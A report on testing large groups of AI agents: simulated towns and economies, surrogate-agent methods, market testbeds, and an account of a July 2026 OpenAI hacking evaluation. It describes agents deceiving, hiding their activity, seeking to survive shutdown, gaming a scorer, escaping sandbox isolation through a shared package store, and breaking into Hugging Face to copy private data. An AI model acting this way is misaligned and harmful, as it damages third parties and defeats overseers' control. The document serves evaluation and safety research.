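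This time the researchers staged emergencies, including phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. Barkley reports that agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" one of the agents. They also tried to hide their activities and developed a language that the researchers found hard to follow. When the agents believed people might shut the experiment down, they explored ways to survive. Barkley does not say how many agents did any of this, or how often, so the account shows only that such behaviour can occur in these worlds.

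Emergence has a commercial interest in the results. Verdict describes it as a builder of autonomous agents and orchestration systems for businesses. Its chief executive used the May study to argue that agents need a separate safety layer based on formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system cannot take certain actions. This interest doesn't make the findings wrong, and the company has released the May study's prompts and logs for others to check. But outside researchers would need to repeat the runs before anyone relied on the results.

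### Replacing the agents with a formula

Long runs with live models are expensive to repeat, and these studies lack repeated runs. Itkin proposes running surrogate agents instead, as Flint and colleagues did in the naming game. Itkin's surrogates use a short formula in place of a table of every possible history, so they can also handle situations that nobody tested the model on.

The clearest example is EconAgent, a simulated economy in which each household runs on a GPT model and decides every month whether to work and how much to spend. The method has seven steps:

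1. Identify what each agent sees. This predicts how the error will change with the number of agents.
2. Check that the outcome depends on behaviour at all, by running the economy with households that choose at random.
3. Put a few thousand questions to a live model, using the simulation's own prompts under varied conditions.
4. Fit a formula to the answers. For EconAgent it has 12 adjustable numbers, six for the decision to work and six for spending.
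5. Calculate from the formula how small the error can become, and at what population size it stops shrinking.
6. Run the surrogates at many population sizes in a rebuilt copy of the economy.
7. Compare the outcome with the published one, which played no part in the fitting.

Itkin collected 3,000 decisions from DeepSeek's chat model for $0.44 and 6,000 for $0.67. After that, the simulation runs on a laptop.

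### When the error shrinks with more agents

Suppose every household reads the same inflation figure and then works with a probability of 60%. In a group of 100, the share that works will typically differ from 60% by about five percentage points, by chance. In a group of 10,000, the typical difference is half a point. Itkin claims that, when all agents see the same aggregate, the error of a surrogate for the average agent likewise shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the population.

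A formula that uses the population average can be wrong when each agent sees only its own neighbours. Suppose 20% of a population has passed on a rumour, and each remaining agent will pass it on only if more than 30% of its neighbours have. The formula predicts that nobody else will. But if 40% of the agents in half the neighbourhoods have passed it on, and none in the other half have, everyone in the first half will. The result is the same whether each neighbourhood contains ten agents or ten thousand.

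In Itkin's copy of the Smallville party, how far the invitation spread depended on how many others each agent knew. When each agent knew about six others, the invitation reached 11.4 of the 25 agents on average, close to the published 13. With four acquaintances each, it reached about 7, and with ten, about 19. When every agent could talk to every other, it reached all 25. Itkin did not have Smallville's actual network, so the match with 13 partly reflects the choice of six.

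Whether individual errors cancel out across a population also depends on the shape of each agent's response. In another test, each household received its own slightly wrong reading of the same economic signal. Spending rose with the signal in nearly a straight line, so readings that were too high cancelled those that were too low, and the error kept falling as the population grew. The decision to work followed a curve that levelled off, so the mistakes did not cancel, and the error stayed at about 0.018 from 100 agents to 3,200. By Itkin's formula, adding agents would stop reducing the error at about 29 agents for work and 25,000 for spending.

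Itkin had predicted that both errors would fall. Two of the five predictions for the work decision failed. The explanation came after the failures, but it accounted for the second one without further fitting. Itkin repeated the test on 13 sets of answers from five companies' models. The main predictions held in 12, and the exception was GPT-4o mini, the smallest model.

The populations in these tests were surrogates given different signals, so the tests check the mathematics of averaging more than how well surrogates match live agents. Itkin also acknowledges filing the predictions in the project's records together with their results, so the records cannot prove that the predictions came first.

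### A law that followed from the accounting

Step 2 of the method overturned one of EconAgent's well-known results. EconAgent had reproduced Okun's law, the observation that output in real economies tends to fall when unemployment rises. The correlation between the two was −0.918 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), which had looked like evidence that language-model households behave like people.

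Itkin replaced the households with ones that tossed a coin each month to decide whether to work. The correlation became −0.998, stronger than with the language model. The simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of households at work. If each worker produces one unit and the number of workers falls from 90 to 80 out of 100, unemployment rises from 10% to 20% and output falls from 90 to 80. Unemployment and output must therefore move in opposite directions, whatever the households' reasons for working.

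EconAgent's other main result, the Phillips curve (wages tend to rise faster when unemployment is low), passed the check. Employment has no direct effect on wages in EconAgent, so the pattern has to come from the households' decisions. The published correlation was −0.619.

The same check would be useful for simulations of AI agents. If a designer lets an agent's energy run down and makes recharging expensive, some agents will die whatever model they run on. A town of agents that choose their actions at random would show how many of Emergence World's deaths came from the rules alone. These agents would also sometimes use the arson tool, which would give a baseline for the crime counts.

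### Variation between runs and between prompts

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but report one representative run of each. They say that exact numbers varied while each town's overall behaviour stayed the same. If "several" means three, and all three runs of a town ended alike, the chance that another run would end differently could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The researchers present the results as illustrations and do not rank the models.

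Even the figures for a single town depend on how people count. For the mixed town, the paper reports 237 violations, the company's post reports 352 crimes, and the language model that searched the logs flagged 600 actions. The last figure includes failed attempts and diary entries that only mentioned a crime. The model's search was particularly unreliable for deception. Only 12 of its 28 accusations in the mixed town held up when checked against the records, and some of the others were against agents who had truthfully reported a theft.

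Prompts can change the outcome as much as a change of model. Itkin varied two features of EconAgent's household prompt, and the correlation behind the Phillips curve moved as follows with 100 surrogate agents:

| | Plain wording | Emphatic wording about inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | −0.43 | +0.04 |
| Model reasons first | −0.73 | −0.66 |

A researcher who used direct answers and emphatic wording would have found no Phillips curve. With a reasoning prompt, closely related models gave correlations of −0.78 and −0.84. Random variation between runs was also large, with a spread of 0.10 to 0.21 around each value in the table. With a short prompt, the correlation strengthened from −0.34 with 20 agents to −0.61 with 500.

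The prompts in Emergence World gave agents conflicting instructions. Every agent had a need called influence, which it could satisfy by asserting "social dominance through physical interactions", but the next sentence described physical violence as criminal. The crime count therefore partly measures how each model resolved this conflict. Models that deal differently with conflicting rules might behave alike under consistent ones.

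### Agents that know the world is artificial

In Emergence World, the prompt described each agent as an AI living in an agent civilisation and named the model it ran on. The description of the arson tool advised using it only if the agent's character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model could reasonably read this as an invitation to play a part in a story.

Emergence AI reports that an agent called Mira treated the human operators as experimental subjects and tested whether its billboard posts could influence them.

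Agents may not treat the town as real, and it is hard to say which way this distorts the results. An agent that regards the town as a game may burn a building more readily than it would delete a customer's files, while one that suspects a test may behave better than usual. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, a model could not tell the copied environment from the real one, so designers can sometimes hide the difference. Hiding it for 15 days would be much harder in a town where agents feud over energy credits. A partial check is to run the town twice, once with the theatrical language and once with plain descriptions of the tools, and compare the crime counts.

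### Missing people and missing money

Deployed agents work for owners who can correct them, refuse to pay them or switch them off, but nobody in Emergence World had that role. Flora's fires continued for days, whereas an owner would probably have stopped the agent after it burned one building. The simulation may therefore exaggerate how long a bad pattern lasts. It may also miss harms that involve people, such as an agent deceiving a customer.

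Simulated money is also a weak substitute for real money, because the outcome depends on how the designer builds the market. Itkin tried to reproduce TwinMarket, a simulated stock exchange whose published results include the sudden large price swings seen in real markets. Itkin fitted surrogate traders to answers from DeepSeek and GPT-4o. These traders followed trends and copied their peers, but they produced no such swings when the setting for how strongly trades move the price was moderate. When Itkin raised only that setting, the same traders produced the swings. As with the engineers' wrong guess about the damping of the bridge at Changi, an error in modeling the agents' environment can change the result even if the measurements of the agents are right.

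The most direct test of validity would compare a simulated population with a deployed one. The studies here make other comparisons. Akkil and colleagues compare simulated towns with one another, and Itkin compares surrogates with published simulations. Researchers could try a direct test on Moltbook, a social network that Fortune (2026) describes as similar to Reddit but open only to posts from AI bots. They could build a copy with the same models and post-ranking rule, run it from the same starting point, and check whether the same topics spread at the same speed. They would need to know which models the real bots run on and what their owners have told them to do.

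### Finding mechanisms and comparing designs

A simulation can still show how something might happen. The record of Kade and Flora suggests a chain of provocation and revenge that a tester can look for in a single instance. The simulated frequencies don't have to be realistic for this, because the situation only has to occur once. A simulation in which nothing goes wrong is much less informative, since the real world may contain situations that the designers left out.

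Simulations can also rank designs. For example, an operator might be choosing between telling agents not to use a dangerous tool and having the software block the tool unless certain conditions hold. Akkil and colleagues favour the block because it works whatever the agent decides. The operator could compare the two designs by simulating the same town many times with each. Errors that affect both designs equally, such as an unrealistic economy, would largely cancel out.

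A ranking can still reverse, as the Phillips results show. Emphatic wording removed the correlation when the model answered directly but barely changed it when the model reasoned first. An operator should therefore repeat the comparison with several models and prompts, and trust the ranking only if it holds in most of them. Surrogates make these repeated comparisons practical when agents respond to a few measurable signals.

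The size of a simulated effect is harder to trust than its direction. Itkin reproduced a simulated epidemic in which agents heard the daily infection rate and decided whether to stay at home. The broadcasts cut peak infections to a seventh of their level without broadcasts. People who hear about an outbreak plausibly go out less, but the factor of seven depends on how DeepSeek answered questions about a made-up town.

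Rates of harm are the result least likely to carry over to other settings. Gemini agents broke the rules in 5.3% of their actions in their own town, but that town had a ready-made tool for arson, constant scarcity and a reward for dominance. A company can't forecast its own agents' violations by multiplying that percentage by the number of actions they take. The OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, shows how easily simulated events can be listed alongside real ones.

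## Tests with real tools and growing groups

The simulated towns gave their agents invented jobs and money. A company that plans to run 300 purchasing agents can run a more realistic test by putting the agents it intends to deploy, with their actual instructions and tools, in an isolated copy of the systems they will use. A controlled environment where several live agents interact through working tools is called a *testbed*. In a staged test, the company might start with ten agents, then add more agents and more kinds of agent in steps, moving on only when it understands the results so far.

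### Assembling the whole system

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, describe how to run such tests when one organisation controls every agent. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, they advise testers to include the agents, the infrastructure the agents share (such as message channels and databases), the controls that will limit them after release, and an environment that responds to what they do.

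The test agents have to match the deployed ones closely, including their prompts and tools. Small changes in wording can alter a group's behaviour, as they did in EconAgent, so Reid and colleagues suggest rewording the prompts without changing their meaning, then checking whether the group still behaves the same way.

The test also has to run for many rounds, because agents respond to what others did earlier. In one of their hypothetical examples, a retailer runs one agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the money tied up in stock. The stock agent orders three months' supply, so the cash agent starts delaying orders. The stock agent then marks every order as critical, the cash agent demands approval for any order above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The retailer loses its bulk discounts, although both agents meet their own targets.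 A test that ended after one exchange would show only a large order and a short delay.

### Four stages and five questions

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages, each of which exposes the organisation to more possible harm than the last:

1. Simple scenarios that give a first idea of how the agents interact.
2. A sandbox with realistic constraints and full isolation.
3. A pilot, in which a few agents do real work under extra safety controls and closer human supervision.
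4. Full deployment with monitoring.

If a stage's results contradict those of an earlier stage, the tester should find out why before going on. The extra supervision in the pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once people step back.

At every stage, the tester has to ask which conclusions the results support. Reid and colleagues divide this question into five kinds of validity, which the table applies to tests of groups.

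| Validity | Question | How a group test could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the situations that matter? | All the agents have the same information and plenty of time |
| Criterion | Do its scores track real outcomes? | Groups that do well on small jobs fail on large ones |
| Construct | Does it measure what the tester cares about? | Counting messages of agreement doesn't measure coordination |
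| External | Do its results hold in other settings? | Agents that share in a simple game hoard in a real negotiation |
| Consequential | What happens if people rely on it and it is wrong? | A clean result with 50 agents persuades a company to run 5,000 |

One proposal for handling weak external validity is to multiply the test's failure rate by a safety factor. A tester who sees failures in 2% of runs and chooses a factor of five would plan for a 10% failure rate. The factor should be larger for complex real-world settings than for constrained ones, but its size is a matter of judgement. A tester who has seen no failures should multiply the highest failure rate that is still plausible given those runs, because any multiple of zero is zero.

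### Agents with many owners

A company can't assemble the whole system if other organisations own some of the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an August report for the Australian government, sort deployments into three tiers according to who makes the rules:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent, so it can test them together.
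- **Federated governance:** several organisations share an environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. None of them can inspect or copy the others' agents.
- **Open environments:** agents meet unknown agents on public infrastructure, with no central authority.

For the federated tier, Reid and colleagues propose that the shared agreement require members to test their agents together in a common sandbox. Some initiatives to build such environments have begun. Without one, a company can test its agents against stand-ins it builds itself, such as copies of its own agent. Reid and colleagues rate this as less valid because the result depends on the company's guesses about how others build their agents. In the open tier, a counterparty may also hide what it can do, so a test can show that it has an ability but not that it lacks one.

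Reid and colleagues consulted industry and found that, as of mid-2026, organisations rarely connected agents on purpose. But agents that work for different employees can interact through shared documents, calendars and code, so even a single company may have a group of agents to test without having planned or noticed it.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, applies the idea of a sandbox to whole markets. It defines a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy can arise by design or by accident, and its boundary with the human economy can be more or less permeable. A testbed is designed and sealed, but Tomašev and colleagues expect that, by default, the agent economy will arise by accident and have a permeable boundary, through which a crash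 among agents could spread to people.

They also note that a completely sealed economy would be useless, because its value comes from exchange with the outside. They suggest, among other things, a separate currency for agents, with controls on converting it into ordinary money. A tester could apply a similar control between the sandbox and the pilot, letting agents make real trades but capping how much money can cross the boundary each day. No single company can do this for a market it shares with others, because the market's permeability depends on what all the participants do.

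### Two simulated markets

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the larger open testbeds, a market built by Microsoft researchers in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for businesses. The agents connect to a central server and can search, send and receive messages, propose orders and pay. In the main scenario, a customer wants one to three Mexican dishes from a restaurant with certain features, such as live music. A purchase has value only if it meets every requirement, and the buying agent has to find the cheapest restaurant that does.

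The researchers tested markets of 33 customers and 99 businesses and of 100 customers and 300 businesses, running each experiment five times. When the agents received a short list of the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. When the agents had to search for themselves, customers did worse with longer lists of results. In the larger restaurant market, going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

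Bansal and colleagues report that performance falls sharply with scale, but by scale they mean the number of search results shown to an agent, not the number of agents. Both market sizes have three businesses per customer, so the larger one is not more crowded. To study crowding, a tester would have to add customers while keeping the number of restaurants fixed. A tester could detect the habit of taking the first offer without a market, by showing one instance the same two offers in both orders, and use the market to measure how much that habit rewards speed.

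*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent testbed that follows agents for much longer. It simulates a second-hand market in which 100 agents buy, sell, negotiate and rate one another for 30 simulated days. Each agent has a persona and a stock of goods taken from real eBay listings, and the software records each item's owner and condition. The study ran three such markets, on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini.

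The researchers then copied the state of each market on day 30 and continued the copies for seven days. In each copy, one of five models took over the same 20 agents, which were given ordinary instructions, given deadlines and sales targets, or told to exploit other traders. Three markets, five models and three sets of instructions gave 45 continuations. Copies of the same market have the same past, so a difference between them comes from what the researchers changed or from chance.

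One failure that Wang and colleagues tracked, promising the same item to several buyers, can't occur in a test with one seller and one buyer. All five models did it under ordinary instructions, 71 times in total. The count rose to 107 when the agents had deadlines, although nobody had told them to break a rule. The platform contributes to the problem because it doesn't reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer. The researchers designed it that way to match markets where people arrange sales by message.

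The results also depended on the surrounding population. In the DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini markets, the deadlines made the 20 tested agents about ten percentage points more likely to be buyers in a deal affected by a seller's false listing or double promise. There was no increase in the GPT-5.5 market. Under instructions to exploit others, the share of sellers' deals that went through despite a missing or overstated item rose from 13.9% to 55.5% for GPT-5.4, but only from 13.1% to 16.2% for GPT-5.5.

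Wang and colleagues ran each condition once, with 100 agents. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the agents within these runs, so they don't measure how much results might vary between runs. *Market-Bench* (2026), another trading test, uses a single configuration with 20 agents and six time steps, and leaves varying the number of agents and the balance of supply and demand to future work. Researchers could run these tests at a series of group sizes, but the published experiments mostly hold size fixed.

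### A warning sign before a threshold

Testing a series of group sizes can show whether an outcome has stopped changing, as it did in many of the naming games. It may also show that a threshold is approaching before any test reaches it. For example, one number, β, measures how strongly each majority-following agent follows the others, and a group with no preference of its own starts to form a lasting majority when β passes 1.

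Below that point the group stays near an even split, but chance still gives one opinion a small lead, m. If all N agents choose again at the same moment, the expected lead in the next round is tanh(β × m), which is close to β × m for a small lead. The agents' random choices add fresh variation, with a variance of about 1/N. In the long run, the variance V of the lead is what survives from the previous round plus what chance adds:

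V = β² × V + 1/N

Rearranging gives

N × V = 1 / (1 − β²)

The fluctuations, scaled by group size, are about 1.3 at a β of 0.5, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. They grow with β because a chance lead takes longer to fade, halving in one round at 0.5, about seven rounds at 0.9 and 69 at 0.99.

Suppose that on some platform β rises by 0.1 for every 100 agents, because agents see more endorsements as the group grows. The threshold is then 1,000 agents.

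| Agents | β | Typical chance lead (percentage points) | N × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| 700 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 900 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 5.3 |

A tester who looked only at the typical lead would see almost no change up to 700 agents, because larger groups average out more of the chance variation. Scaling by group size removes this effect. The tester can then use the formula to calculate β at each size, plot the values, and extend the line to β = 1. With perfect measurements, the tester could find the threshold of 1,000 agents using only groups of 300, 500 and 700. The bridge engineers could have done the same with the damping.

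Measurements are noisy, and the noise gets worse near the threshold because successive rounds resemble one another. Measuring the variance to within about 10% takes roughly 240 rounds with 300 agents, 580 with 700 and 1,900 with 900. That is 72,000 decisions at the smallest size and 1.7 million at the largest. A better measure in small groups is the share of a lead that survives from one round to the next, which is β itself. With 300 agents and 240 rounds, this gives β to within about 0.06, while the variance at a β of 0.3 is hard to distinguish from the variance at 0.

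The formula depends on details that a tester has to check. If agents update one at a time, the scaled fluctuations are 1/(1 − β), or 10 at a β of 0.9. The approximation also fails very close to the threshold, so the value of 50 at a β of 0.99 would appear only in groups of tens of thousands. For most of the models that De Marzo and colleagues measured, β fell as the group grew, so a growing group would approach 1 from above. Fluctuations also give a warning in that direction, growing around the majority from about 0.3 at a β of 1.5 to 2.3 at 1.1.

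Fluctuations can also grow with group size when no threshold is near, which creates a false alarm. Agents that never see one another but read the same news will tend toward the same choices on the same days. If this produces a correlation of just 0.005 between any two agents, the scaled fluctuations are about 2.5 with 300 agents and 5.5 with 900. The tester can separate the two causes by hiding the agents' choices from one another and repeating the test. If the fluctuations stay large, they come from the shared news.

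### Thresholds without a warning

The method fails when agents don't react at all until a limit is passed. For example, suppose coding agents are told to delete old files when a shared folder holds more than 200, and each agent leaves four files there. With 10, 30 or 50 agents, no agent deletes anything, so there are no fluctuations to measure. With 51 agents, the folder holds 204 files, and all the agents start deleting at once. A tester could find this with a single instance and a folder of 250 files, but would miss it by testing only groups of up to 50.

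The choice of measurement also matters. In the retry example, no requests fail with 300, 600 or 900 agents, but the load on the service rises steadily towards its limit. A tester who tracked only failures would miss the rising load.

### Missing agents and unfinished effects

Some effects need an unusual agent to start them. If one agent in 1,000 has instructions that make it spread a false rumour, a group of 50 has a 5% chance of including one, and the tester would need about 3,000 agents for a 95% chance. In a 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately adding a malfunctioning or hostile agent to the group, and also testing with failing tools, contradictory goals and missing information. They warn against treating a lack of failures under normal conditions as proof of safety. This approach tests only the kinds of bad agent that the tester thinks of.

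The mix of models and owners is harder to reproduce. Five models with shares in steps of 10% allow 1,001 possible mixes, and varying the instructions adds more. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or almost 90 agents per person, according to Reid and colleagues' 2026 report. Agents with the same owner may well share instructions, so a test that gave every agent its own owner would understate how often they act together.

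A test may end before slow effects have fully developed. In the second-hand markets, new safety failures were still developing from start to finish during the last ten of the 30 days, so a 20-day test would have missed some of them, and a 60-day test might have found more. The population of agents also changes after the test. The 2026 report gives the example of a reservation agent that passes its tests in a market with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, dozens of agents with new strategies may be competing for the same few places. Reid and colleagues advise updating the test environment regularly and treating old results as probably out of date.

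The number of model calls required limits all of these remedies. Wang and colleagues released records of 357,608 model calls, with one run per condition. Ten runs per condition would take about 3.6 million calls, and ten runs with 1,000 agents instead of 100 would take about 36 million, even if each agent made no more calls than before. If agents read one another's messages, the number of pairs that can exchange them grows from 4,950 to 499,500.

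### How many runs a claim of safety needs

Running 100 agents together for 30 days produces thousands of decisions but only one observation of how the group behaves. Because the agents affect one another, counting them as 100 separate tests would greatly overstate the evidence.

If a group of a given size finishes n independent runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the chance of failure in a run is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 95% after one clean run and 45% after five. Lowering it to 10% takes 29 clean runs, 5% takes 59 and 1% takes 299. To claim a 5% limit for four group sizes with 95% confidence overall, the tester needs 86 clean runs at each size.

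These limits apply to runs of the same length as the test. If a 30-day run has a 5% chance of failing, and each month is independent of the last, a group that runs for a year has about a 46% chance of at least one failure. The safety factor is in addition to any adjustment for longer runs.

Runs that start from the same saved state take less compute but are not fully independent. If a tester runs 59 copies of one market's day-30 state for a week and sees no failures, the result applies only to the week after that particular month. Another month might have left different debts, ratings and unresolved disputes. To support a claim about the market in general, the sample must include many different starting histories.

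Most of these runs should probably include a deliberate shock, such as a failed tool or a burst of false messages. The bridge's sway sometimes needed a trigger, and 59 runs without one provide little evidence about whether a brief fault could make a group fail. A tester with a fixed budget may learn more from 30 runs with a shock than from 60 without one. The failure rate then applies only to groups that have had a shock, so the tester needs a separate estimate of how often shocks occur.

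### Going beyond the largest group tested

Clean runs with 300 agents, however many, do not by themselves show how 3,000 agents would behave. Applying the result to the larger group requires a reason to think that the additional agents will change nothing important.

The best evidence for extending a model to larger groups is a successful prediction. A tester could fit a model to groups of 10, 30 and 100 agents and write down what it predicts for 300 before running the 300. At Changi, a formula based on one bridge gave a usable warning about another in this way. If the prediction holds, extending the model to 1,000 agents seems reasonable to me, but extending it to 100,000 seems much less so, because the model has been tested on only a threefold increase. If the prediction fails, something in the group depends on size in a way the model leaves out.

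It also helps if adding agents doesn't change each agent's surroundings, as when a purchasing agent always deals with the same five suppliers and those suppliers don't run short. The scaled fluctuations, N × V, help check this. If N × V stays level as the group grows, each agent's behaviour is linked to that of a limited number of others, and a larger group is likely to behave like several smaller ones side by side. If it keeps rising, as in the table, the links extend across the whole group, and results from 300 agents shouldn't be applied to 3,000. Even if N × V stays level, there could still be a hard limit like the one in the folder example.

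If no such argument is available, an operator can cap the population at the largest size it has tested. Reid and colleagues include caps on the number of agents running at once among their controls, though mainly to contain agents that keep running after their supervisor has stopped. A company can impose a cap on its own agents, and a marketplace can impose one on its members, but nobody has the authority to set one for the open internet.

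## The July 2026 OpenAI evaluation, where separate runs became one group

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of runs that it meant to keep separate, each testing a single model's hacking skill. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the evaluation, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

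### What OpenAI meant to measure

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

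The test includes 198 tasks, 22% of the total, that no model has ever solved. Many of them are probably impossible because the flaw doesn't allow the attack. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from this set, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. This may be partly because agents with hard tasks work longer and have more chances to come across other agents. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part in the discussions.

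### The store that joined the runs

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, but all of them could use the same internal package store, Artifactory, which OpenAI had provided only for installing software. The store did not separate its users, so an agent could see traces of what others had fetched and leave entries for them to read.

Late on 8 July, an agent that took the name PHASEONE10841 from its task decided that the task was impossible and left a note in the store asking for ideas. Other agents found the note and answered, and the place where they wrote became a message board. The group then grew as follows:

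| Date (UTC) | The group |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The main board opens at about 23:00 |
| 9 July | 53 agents have posted after three hours and 76 after six; one agent starts assigning work to others |
| 10 July | OpenAI launches more agents, and many of them find the board |
| 11 July | Messages peak, and hundreds of agents switch to the attack |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at about 01:30, including the main coordinators of the attack |
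| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data.

Other agents had started a different board in the same store about five hours earlier, but it stayed small. The models and the store were the same, so the agents' dispositions alone can't explain why only the later board drew over a thousand agents. Chance, or some small difference in how the boards worked, probably mattered too.

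### Roles, rules and a mistaken goal

About ten hours after the main board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and passed on its research. The new agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to that agent.

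The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could own a resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. The rules worked unevenly. In one case, a team waited for an unresponsive owner, announced a countdown and took over only when nobody objected. In another, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, heard nothing and went ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

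Within hours, the group had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days working together on ways to deceive that check. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not set up such a check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. Many agents joined the attack because they hoped that Hugging Face's systems held information about the scorer.

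Most of the agents were copies of one model, so the board provided little independent check on the mistake. The group's reasoning about the scorer became more elaborate, but the number of agents did not make the premise more likely to be true.

### How willing the agents were

Once an agent had shown that a way into Hugging Face worked, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% in less than a day. Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. The reasons included information about the scorer for 97 agents, and task solutions or records of other runs for 89. Only 25 had a direct assignment or a place in a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

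Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen access but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. These concerns rarely changed what agents did. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

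Agents also differed in how much they would give up for the group. Some ran experiments that could end their own run, usually when they had little budget left or believed they had already failed. Others hesitated, and coordinators pressed them to keep their promises. One agent proposed a way for agents whose runs had ended to report to the board on how the scoring worked. Several others tried it, but the agent that proposed it removed its own version minutes before finishing because the method might have hurt its score.

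### What one isolated run would have shown

An isolated agent would probably still have tried to cheat. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open. Without help from other agents, it tried and failed to reach the internet by misusing the package store. OpenAI later reviewed the main model's training and found that this kind of probing had become more common in at least one of the runs. A tester would have had a good chance of seeing the tendency by giving one instance an impossible task and plenty of time, then reading the transcript.

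The score alone could have been misleading because nothing checked how an agent obtained its flag. An isolated agent that calculated a flag would have appeared to solve the task.

Several other things needed the group:

- **Pooled findings.** One agent suggested how to calculate the flags, and another, which had retrieved its own flag, confirmed the method. An agent with an impossible task had no real flag to compare.
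- **Division of labour.** During the attack, agents specialised in different parts of the work, and some of them did little but coordinate.
- **Sacrifice.** An experiment that ends an agent's run is useless to that agent, but its results can help those still running.
- **Persistence beyond one budget.** The founder's research continued after the handover. On 19 July, agents running on a different model, in a separate evaluation, found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain privileged access.

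Wijk and colleagues believe that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones. They say they can't tell how hard each milestone was without further experiments, or how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, the group had still not found the general method of fooling the scorer that it was looking for.

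### Earlier signals, and who noticed the attack

Agents had used the store as a message board for about two months before July. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking whether anyone had a file it could not reach, and others found such notes the next day. Around 26 May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the store this way, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

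On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the store. OpenAI took it offline, built a new one with tighter restrictions, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not known about the board or understood what it meant. Agents were leaving notes in the new store about 19 hours after the start of the first new run that Wijk and colleagues examined.

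Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's systems started a separate investigation, and on 20 July the two companies found the same credentials in both cases. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who called analysing agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring".

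OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have caught the early activity more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, when it already knew what to look for.

### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the training that produced the behaviour, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or any attacks on unrelated targets. OpenAI could also redact the published report, although the investigators say they disclosed in it any redactions important to their conclusions.

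Access to data made a large difference. On their first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated covered about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, they received transcripts from nearly all of the agents that had used the board. To check that the set was nearly complete, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to an agent in it.

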